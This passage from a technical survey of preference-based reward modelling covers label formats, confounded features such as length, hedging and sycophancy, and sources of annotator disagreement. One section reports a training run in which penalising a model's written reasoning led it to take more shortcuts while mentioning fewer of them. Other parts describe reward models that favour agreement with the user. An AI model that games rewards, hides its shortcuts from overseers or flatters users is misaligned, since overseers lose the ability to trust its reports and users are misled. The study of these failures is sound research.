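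The calculation also requires the right formula. In a version of the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, the chance of choosing A is u_A/(u_A + u_B). A 75% win rate then means that A is worth three times as much as B, which fits utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 as well as 0.03 and 0.01. The comparisons give the ratio between the two answers' utilities but not how much the question matters. For this case, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove a lower bound that grows with |S|. It is higher than the √|S| bound for error-free comparisons because it allows some questions to matter more than others, whereas the √|S| bound holds even when the utilities for every question add up to 1. They note that earlier work using the usual exponential formula found that noisy comparisons can be enough to learn an optimal policy.

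Even with a known formula, an even split may not mean that two answers are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. An annotator who knows no physics might judge the two sky answers by their tone and choose each about half the time, although B's false claim makes it much worse. Xing models the logarithm of the odds as

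η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference the annotator would find after careful thought, β is now the attention paid to that pair, and η is a default leaning, for example towards fluent answers. The choices reveal only the sum. For any Δ and β, some value of η fits the data perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind cannot separate the three. Attention is also costly to do without. When it is low, the number of labels needed to learn which answer is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so halving the attention quadruples the number of labels.

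If different people label the pair, an even split may instead come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

People often decide faster when their preference is strong, so response times can also indicate its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) orders comparisons by speed within groups, such as all those by one annotator, because some people are generally slower than others. It then trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the decision was faster. With simulated response times, the method matched standard training using 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences.

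### Labels for slight preferences and ties

A more direct approach is to ask annotators how strong their preference is. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, note that the developers of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, collected four levels of preference but merged the top two and discarded the rest. They propose keeping every level by turning each label into a number Z between 0 and 1. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and a tie 0.5, and the reward model minimises

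loss = −Z · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) · log σ(r_B − r_A).

For "slightly better", the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log 3, or about 1.1. For a tie, it is lowest when the rewards are equal. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

The method assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the share of people who prefer A. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This makes the label precise, but it then measures expected agreement rather than strength of preference. Nearly everyone would prefer a version without a spelling mistake, so the guideline would put that preference at the top of the scale even if nobody cared much about it.

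They tested the method by training two small reward models on labels with different numbers of levels. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

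The choice of labels changed accuracy by about half a percentage point at most on pairs similar to the training data. A larger reward model generated all the labels in a way that met the assumption about averages. The gains therefore show what finer labels could add if annotators used them as intended, but the experiment did not test whether annotators do so.

A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on familiar pairs by about one percentage point for both models, but the RewardBench results were mixed. Training only on ties failed because a reward model can fit such data by giving every response the same score.

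Other methods convert strength labels into margins, which set how far apart training should push two answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces the strength levels equally by default, but annotators may see a much bigger step between "better" and "much better" than between "slightly better" and "better".

### Whether people can supply reliable numbers

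The main objection to cardinal feedback is that people use numbers inconsistently. The experts who judged Chinese paintings, for example, agreed less when rating them than when comparing them. Amanatidis and colleagues show that their theoretical guarantee still holds, with a worse constant, if every reported value is within a fixed factor of the truth. That would cover an annotator who sometimes doubles or halves a value, but not one who mistakes a dangerous answer for a good one.

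Whitfill and Slocum tried to make strength of preference easier to quantify by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Annotators still compare two responses, but they express the difference in a familiar unit, money. Five annotators judged more than 25,000 pairs and reported that each pair took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

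The researchers then tested whether these amounts predict which model people want. In 401 trials, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. A method trained on the payment figures picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO trained on plain comparisons. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the payment-based method succeeded 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

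In a full training run, the two methods gave the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% for payments and 51.1% for comparisons. When the researchers weighted each case by willingness to pay, payments scored 56.7% and comparisons 52.8%. Comparisons did better on differences of style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. This trade-off is expected if the payment figures direct training towards the cases that matter most. However, nobody had to pay, and people may state amounts they would not spend. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues found only a small gain from using annotators' stated strength of preference, and it was not statistically significant.

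### When both answers are good or both are bad

Even if we knew the exact difference in reward between every two responses to a prompt, we still wouldn't know how good either response was. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only these differences, so its predictions stay the same if a constant c(x), which can vary by prompt, is added to the reward of every response to prompt x. Scores of 5 and 3 fit the comparisons exactly as well as −3 and −5. Two excellent explanations of the sky can produce the same comparison data as two dangerous answers about a drug dose. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

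The unknown constant does no harm in standard RLHF. It multiplies the weight exp(r/λ) of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Differences in reward are enough because the policy selects only among responses to the same prompt.

Developers run into problems when they compare scores with a fixed threshold, for instance to block unsafe answers or pass hard questions to another model. The same score might go to the best of several bad answers on one prompt and to a mediocre answer on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for these uses.

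Comparing answers to different prompts would link the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons significantly improve reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt are very similar. Annotators could also be given a refusal to rank among the responses. If they prefer the refusal to both answers, both answers are bad.

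### Acceptable answers that lose

Annotators can also judge absolute quality by marking each answer as acceptable or not. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements in Malaysia, where ethnic, religious and regional differences often affect what counts as a good answer. For example, people asked when the country became independent might accept 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

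The researchers drew topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and used a language model to turn them into prompts. Language models then wrote three answers to each prompt, one meant to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position. Three randomly assigned participants judged each answer separately and gave a short reason. They could accept all three answers or none. After quality checks, the study had 20 participants, 107 prompts and 963 judgements.

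On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Picking a single winner on these prompts would discard an answer with majority support. Another 21 prompts had only one answer with majority support, and one prompt had none. Individual participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of their 321 judgements of a prompt. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

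Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one answer with majority support. The 79% figure therefore shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but it is not evidence that they agreed on which ones. Their written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had real support. Under a stricter standard, 23 prompts (21.5%) had more than one answer that all three participants accepted, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

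On 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for first place, so an arbitrary rule decided the winner. Chua and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent Malaysia and that three judgements per prompt are too few to show much about disagreement. They think 79% is probably too low, because random assignment sometimes gave regional or ethnic questions to people from other backgrounds. But it could instead be too high, because the models sometimes gave similar, cautious answers, and accepting two of those is weak evidence of accepting different points of view.

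Participants may have preferred one of the answers they accepted, but the study did not ask them. It also did not train a model. A reward model would still give the losing answer a score, but the policy might discard it. With a small KL weight, a modest reward gap is enough to make the optimal policy almost never give the lower-scoring answer, even if every participant had accepted it.

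## The reasons behind a judgement, which a score leaves out

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and an annotator marks one of two answers as worse. The losing answer opens with "I'm not certain, but", then gives ten days, which is far longer than food-safety agencies advise. It ends with two paragraphs on reheating that the user did not ask for. The annotator may have objected to the hesitant opening, the wrong figure or the extra paragraphs. Each objection calls for a different correction, but the label is the same for all three. A model trained on that label might learn to sound more confident and still recommend ten days.

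### Criterion, location and reason

The label omits the criterion that decided the choice, such as accuracy or brevity. It also omits which part of the response fell short and why the annotator thought so. Knowing one of these does not reveal the others. If the annotator ticks a box marked "inaccurate", the developer still has to find the false sentence. If the annotator highlights the sentence saying that rice keeps for ten days, the objection could be to the figure or to the lack of a source. Even someone who knows both the criterion and the sentence may misjudge the reason. One annotator might call the figure inaccurate because ten days is unsafe, and another because they wrongly believe that rice keeps for a month. The model should learn only from the first annotator. A written critique can state all three, but a score or a comparison cannot, which is the argument for training on critiques.

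### Two features that rise together

A reward model has to work out the criteria from patterns across many labels, and some patterns do not contain the answer. Suppose it scores responses on two features:

r = a · accuracy + b · length.

Suppose also that accuracy and length always rise together in the data, as they do in the sky example, where answer A is both more accurate and longer. If the better answer in a pair is ahead by d on both features, the Bradley-Terry model gives

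P(better answer preferred) = σ(a·d + b·d) = σ((a + b)·d).

The prediction depends only on a + b, so any weights a and b with the same sum fit the data equally well. A million more comparisons of this kind would measure the sum more precisely but would not show how it is split between a and b. The split matters once the policy writes responses unlike those in the data. The table shows how much reward three changes to a response would add.

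| Weights | Accuracy +1, length +1 | Length +1 only | Accuracy −1, length +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a = 0, b = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With both weights at 1, padding an answer adds a point of reward without making it more accurate, and a long false answer can outscore a short true one. At a KL weight of 0.1, the extra point multiplies the odds of the padded version over the plain one by e^10, or about 22,000.

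Training still divides influence between length and accuracy, but for reasons unrelated to what annotators value. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them by the same amount, so they end up equal. If the language model instead represents length on a scale three times as large as accuracy, length ends up with nine times the influence, because both its weight and the number that weight multiplies are three times as large.

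Real features are seldom so perfectly matched, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in practice. Comparisons don't determine a unique reward, however many are collected, and a feature that merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it.

### One score for a long response

A single score also gives no location for a fault. In policy-gradient training, the change to the model's parameters after one attempt is proportional to

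A · Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)),

where y_t is the t-th token, the sum runs over the whole response, and A is the advantage, or the reward minus the average. The same A multiplies every token. If the rice answer scores below average, training makes its sound advice on reheating less likely along with the false figure. DPO has the same property, because it works with the probability of the whole response.

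Training can assign credit to the right tokens only by averaging over many samples, so that unrelated features cancel out, as Morris and colleagues describe. The number of samples needed grows with the length of the response. Suppose a response contains T independent choices, each of which raises or lowers the reward by the same amount. Distinguishing one choice's effect from the noise of the others by two standard errors takes about 4(T − 1) samples, which is 16 for five choices and about 2,000 for 500. Averaging also credits an empty opening such as "Great question" if the model usually explains things well after it.

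The reward model has a harder task than the policy. The policy varies its responses and receives a score for each one, whereas the reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, usually with one label per pair. The reward model typically computes its score from its internal state at the last token, so a developer can't tell from the score which sentence lowered it. Researchers find out what a reward model has learned by changing one feature of a response at a time and measuring how the score changes.

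### Length and formatting

Length is the classic example. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models often gave long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they were.

Recent results are more mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should pick the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the ordinary answers but usually picked the correct answer once it was long, so its b in the two-feature formula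 is positive. Several newer models were more likely to pick the incorrect answer when the correct one was long, so their b is negative. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with the reward models' (+0.36).

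The training data suggest where this came from. When only one of two responses used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the reward models chose the formatted version 89.5% of the time. People mostly agreed with the reward models about these pairs, so readers may want the formatting. Jargon is a clearer case of a wrong reason. When only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, yet in the controlled pairs the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

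### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by adding the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When the answer was wrong, all five models tended to score the plain version higher than the hedged one, although a wrong answer does less harm if the reader knows it is uncertain. Annotators may have had good reason to choose confident answers, since writers who know something tend to state it plainly, but the labels don't distinguish knowledge from a confident tone.

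Correcting for one wrong reason to prefer a response, such as its length, can strengthen another, such as its stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading reward model and subtracted points in proportion to the length of each response. The heaviest penalty shortened responses from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

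Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models then score the lack of hedging as confidence. The training runs do not show that this is why accuracy fell, because shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore also encourage sycophancy, although it did not change significantly in the training runs.

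### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, has proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases when it was wrong and in 60% to nearly 100% when it was right. They then tried to correct biases by finding the direction in a reward model's internal state that corresponds to a feature and removing it. This reduced the biases about length and hedging, but it could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without drawbacks such as less agreement with users who were right. Users are often right, so agreement and accuracy overlap in the data, much as length and accuracy do.

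Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training enlarges such a preference. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over the agreeing responses, M₀ the average over those that correct the user, and Z the average over all responses. Under the optimal policy, the share of agreeing responses changes by

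p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z.

Training makes the model favour whichever response earns more reward. Suppose the starting model agrees 20% of the time and agreement always earns 0.5 more reward than correction. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 29% with λ = 1, or to 97% with λ = 0.1. If correction earned 0.5 more instead, the rate would fall to 13% with λ = 1, or to 0.2% with λ = 0.1.

To measure that tendency, Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions on which the user was mistaken and collected 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then generated N responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing N raised sycophancy on the questions where agreeing responses scored higher on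 average and reduced it on the others.

Some of the preference for agreement comes from annotators. According to Shapira and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. An annotator may choose the response that agrees because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Clearer instructions might help in the first case, but the second requires annotators who know the subject. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, though they did not test this.

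Replacing people with a language model that has written principles does not solve the problem if training keeps only the model's verdicts. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model compared responses using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. We cannot tell from the weight alone whether Gemma disregarded that principle or chose sycophantic responses for their other qualities. Language models used as judges may also favour sycophancy more than people do. In controlled pairs tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the models chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

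### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more details. The run was small and not part of any production model.

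Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa use the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

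This penalty was automatic, not a human label, and Google knew what it objected to, but the number did not include the reason. At the start of the run, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of the shortcuts it took, so it could lower the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. It mostly mentioned fewer. Annotators create the same incentive when they mark down an answer that admits to a guess, because the model can improve its score by still guessing but no longer admitting it.

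### When more data can separate the features

Defenders of preference training can reply that features such as accuracy and length seldom match perfectly. A large and varied dataset includes short accurate answers and long wrong ones, and with enough such pairs, only one weighting of the two features fits the labels. They are right in principle, because if the comparisons cover every kind of response and annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the labels determine every reward up to a constant for each prompt. The developer can then predict which response annotators will prefer without knowing their reasons.

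How much data this takes depends on how closely the features are linked. In ordinary linear regression, the number of examples needed to estimate one weight to a given precision grows as 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two features. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies that number by about 5 and a correlation of 0.99 by about 50, while at a correlation of 1 no amount of data is enough.

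Developers can also add the missing pairs deliberately. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected responses to exaggerate a feature such as vagueness, then trained reward models to score these versions below the preferred responses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest drops on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose by about four or five percentage points on list formatting and sycophancy, which they attribute to overcorrection. The design of the new pairs may have contributed, because each one compared a good answer without the feature to a worse answer with it. The feature was therefore still correlated with quality, but negatively. Pairs of equal quality that differ in one feature would better isolate how much weight the reward model gives that feature.

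The data also have to cover what the policy goes on to write. Once a policy starts padding its answers, annotators can supply the information that the original pairs lacked by comparing a padded version with a plain one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of older responses can reliably distinguish removing a bias from shifting it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that they surveyed reported the evidence needed to tell which had happened.

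More labels do not help when annotators favour the wrong feature. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training increases sycophancy even with unlimited data if annotators favour agreement on balance. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard Bradley-Terry reward model was generally the least accurate of those tested, particularly when its training data contained many sycophantic examples. To correct this bias, the developer needs information from outside the labels. *From Constitutions to Control* adds such information by requiring the weight on any undesirable behaviour to be zero or negative. This manually supplies one of the reasons missing from the scores, but only for behaviours someone has listed.

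## What annotator disagreement consists of

Annotators often disagree, and preference labels also leave out the reasons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs, and all three agreed on only 57.8% of them. Standard reward modelling treats such disagreements as random error around one shared scale of quality. Some are errors, but others arise because people have no opinion, form one on the spot, understand the question differently or want different things.

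### Five sources of disagreement

Several good test cases come from PRISM, a dataset described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). People in many countries chatted with language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some happened to rate the same answer to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a person's scores differed in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML.

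In one case the model only repeated the user's sentence, and the same annotator scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 looks like a mistake that the annotator would correct after reading the response properly.

Another person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello". It is hard to imagine an opinion that would explain all three scores, and Ghafouri and colleagues class them as non-attitudes, answers from someone who has no opinion on the question.

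A third person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The answer seems fair to someone thinking about balance and evasive to someone who wants a straight reply. This is a constructed preference, meaning that the annotator forms a judgement from whatever considerations come to mind. Each score reflects something the person cares about, but neither is a settled view.

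Annotators with settled views can also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. To test for this, researchers can define the word and see whether the disagreement shrinks. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Two people in the same group agreed 73.9% of the time when asked whether they personally found a post hateful, 72.5% when given a short definition of hate speech, and 93.7% when given detailed guidelines. But the detailed guidelines also discouraged people from using their own judgement, so they would have hidden differences in values as well as in how people understood the word. A cleaner test would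 define the word and still ask for a personal view.

Annotators who agree on what the words mean can still differ in their values. In one pair from the preference dataset MultiPref, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer refuses and the other offers ideas. Two annotators can understand both answers and still disagree about whether a model should help with such a game.

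The stored labels do not distinguish these cases. Suppose someone's father has died and they ask how to close his bank account. Answer A lists every step, while answer B offers condolences and gives fewer steps. Of 100 annotators, 70 choose A as the more helpful answer.

| Source | How the 70–30 split could arise |
|---|---|
| Slips | All 100 prefer A, but 30 click the wrong button |
| Non-attitudes | 40 prefer A, and the other 60 have no view and split evenly |
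| Constructed preferences | Each person would choose A on 70% of occasions |
| Different readings | 70 take "helpful" to mean informative and 30 take it to mean comforting |
| Different values | All read "helpful" the same way, but 70 put efficiency first and 30 put kindness first |

In every row, the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of log(70/30), or 0.85. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at a KL weight of 0.1 produces A about 4,800 times as often as the other answer. That is right if the 30 people made a mistake, but if they wanted kindness, the policy almost never gives them the answer they prefer.

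### Measurement before aggregation

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what their labels measure before deciding how to combine them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Combining labels can reveal what people prefer only if the labels measure preferences.
2. A label measures a preference only if the annotator has one and the task captures it.
3. On abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden questions, people often answer without a settled preference or interpret the question in different ways.
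4. Developers increasingly ask annotators questions of this kind, for instance about harm or political neutrality.

The third premise rests on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that people without an opinion answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists also found that people may choose one option and then give the rejected one a higher score. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of model responses often disagree.

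The premises don't apply equally to all preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. They object to treating such a preference the same as a coin flip, or as a wording-driven response that the model should not learn from.

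Defenders of current practice can reply that unstable answers cancel out in a large dataset. Let q be the share of annotators who have no view, s the chance that they choose A anyway, and p the share of the others who prefer A. Then

P(A chosen) = (1 − q)p + qs.

If annotators without a view choose at random, s is 1/2, and their answers narrow the winner's margin but cannot change the winner. Suppose instead that half the annotators have no view and choose the longer answer, B, 70% of the time. If 60% of the others prefer A, then A gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 45% of the choices, and B wins. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on whether unstable answers lean in one direction.

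### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to test an annotator's consistency: repeating an item at a later time, rewording a request, reversing the order of a pair, and presenting several items that concern the same value. None of these tests detects whether annotators read a word differently from one another, because someone can apply an unusual reading consistently.

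PRISM looked for cases where one person had rated answers to two nearly identical prompts, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 out of 683 pairs (19.9%). PRISM also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs. Both figures probably overstate the instability, because different answers can deserve different scores. PRISM showed people up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers as well as identical prompts.

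The strictest test required the same prompt, answer and model, which left 44 inconsistent cases with an average difference of 35 points. The researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts such as slips, and one as a real but unsettled view. Their classification depended on whether they could imagine a reasonable preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages as non-attitudes, although a careless movement of the slider could produce the same scores. Because they classified only inconsistent ratings, the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

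### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated each of 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). No prompt appeared twice, but seven pairs were similar enough to compare.

Three of these pairs made essentially the same request in different words. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In one pair, the first prompt asked how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and the second asked how to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

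The average ratings for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more annotators would not remove such a gap, because the wording shifted the whole group's ratings. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some readers may see a real difference between ignoring alarms and raising power output.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful by the researchers' criteria, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to an animal. People rated the milder prompt as worse by more than 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as non-attitudes, but misreading the prompts would also explain them.

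### What a consistency filter removes

To see how unstable ratings affect majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator an inconsistency score. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings.

A score near 1 means the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points on the 100-point scale.

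Its appendix implies smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6. In simulated panels of five people, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The headline figure probably comes from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. PluriHarms also contains an unusually large share of borderline prompts, where verdicts flip most easily.

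More consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements bias the labels towards permissiveness. But filtering out inconsistent annotators might also remove people who have good reasons to be permissive.

The inconsistency score cannot settle this because it does not measure whether people repeat their judgements. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. One annotator rates all five at 95 and gets a score of 0, or perfectly consistent. Another rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in order of severity. If their ratings vary just as much across the whole dataset, this second annotator's score is 1, the same as for random grouping. The filter would keep the first annotator, who objects to the topic, and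 remove the second, who distinguishes between requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal characteristics barely predicted annotators' inconsistency, so removing inconsistent annotators would not obviously exclude a particular demographic group. It could still reduce the influence of a minority viewpoint. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, although annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation. A fairer filter would check whether annotators rate repeated items the same way. If a lenient annotator gives the same ratings a week later, there is no reason to dismiss them as noise.

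Filtering annotators by their agreement with other people is riskier still. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare pairs of answers and left one out for agreeing less with the rest (0.49, against 0.56 among the other five). That person may have been careless or may have had different standards, and the agreement figures don't show which.

### Disagreement as information

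Many researchers in natural language processing think annotator disagreement should be preserved. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where people genuinely disagree, where the question is subjective, or where more than one answer is plausible. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate this variation from errors such as misclicks, which better annotator training or a better interface can reduce. They argue that variation is worth keeping because it reflects the range of human values, even where it does not make models more accurate.

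There is good evidence that some disagreement is stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet when they saw the same pairs later in reverse order, nobody changed a rating by more than one point. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose a single label 83% of the time, so most of the variation came from differences between people rather than individual uncertainty. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues predicted ratings significantly better when they tailored the predictions to each annotator,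 which would be impossible if people disagreed only by chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets where several annotators compared each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. The table shows the main causes, which can overlap.

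| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disputes did not involve a factual error or a broken answer. In one example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either the 356-word answer or the 53-word one.

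Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, without asking the annotators, and did not test whether people would choose the same way again. Someone who picks the long necklace answer today might pick the short one tomorrow. The study shows that disagreement usually has an intelligible cause, which is compatible with Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that many preferences are constructed on the spot. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested predicted similar gaps in reward between responses whether annotators had agreed or disagreed, even after training on every individual label.

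### The boundary between hateful and offensive

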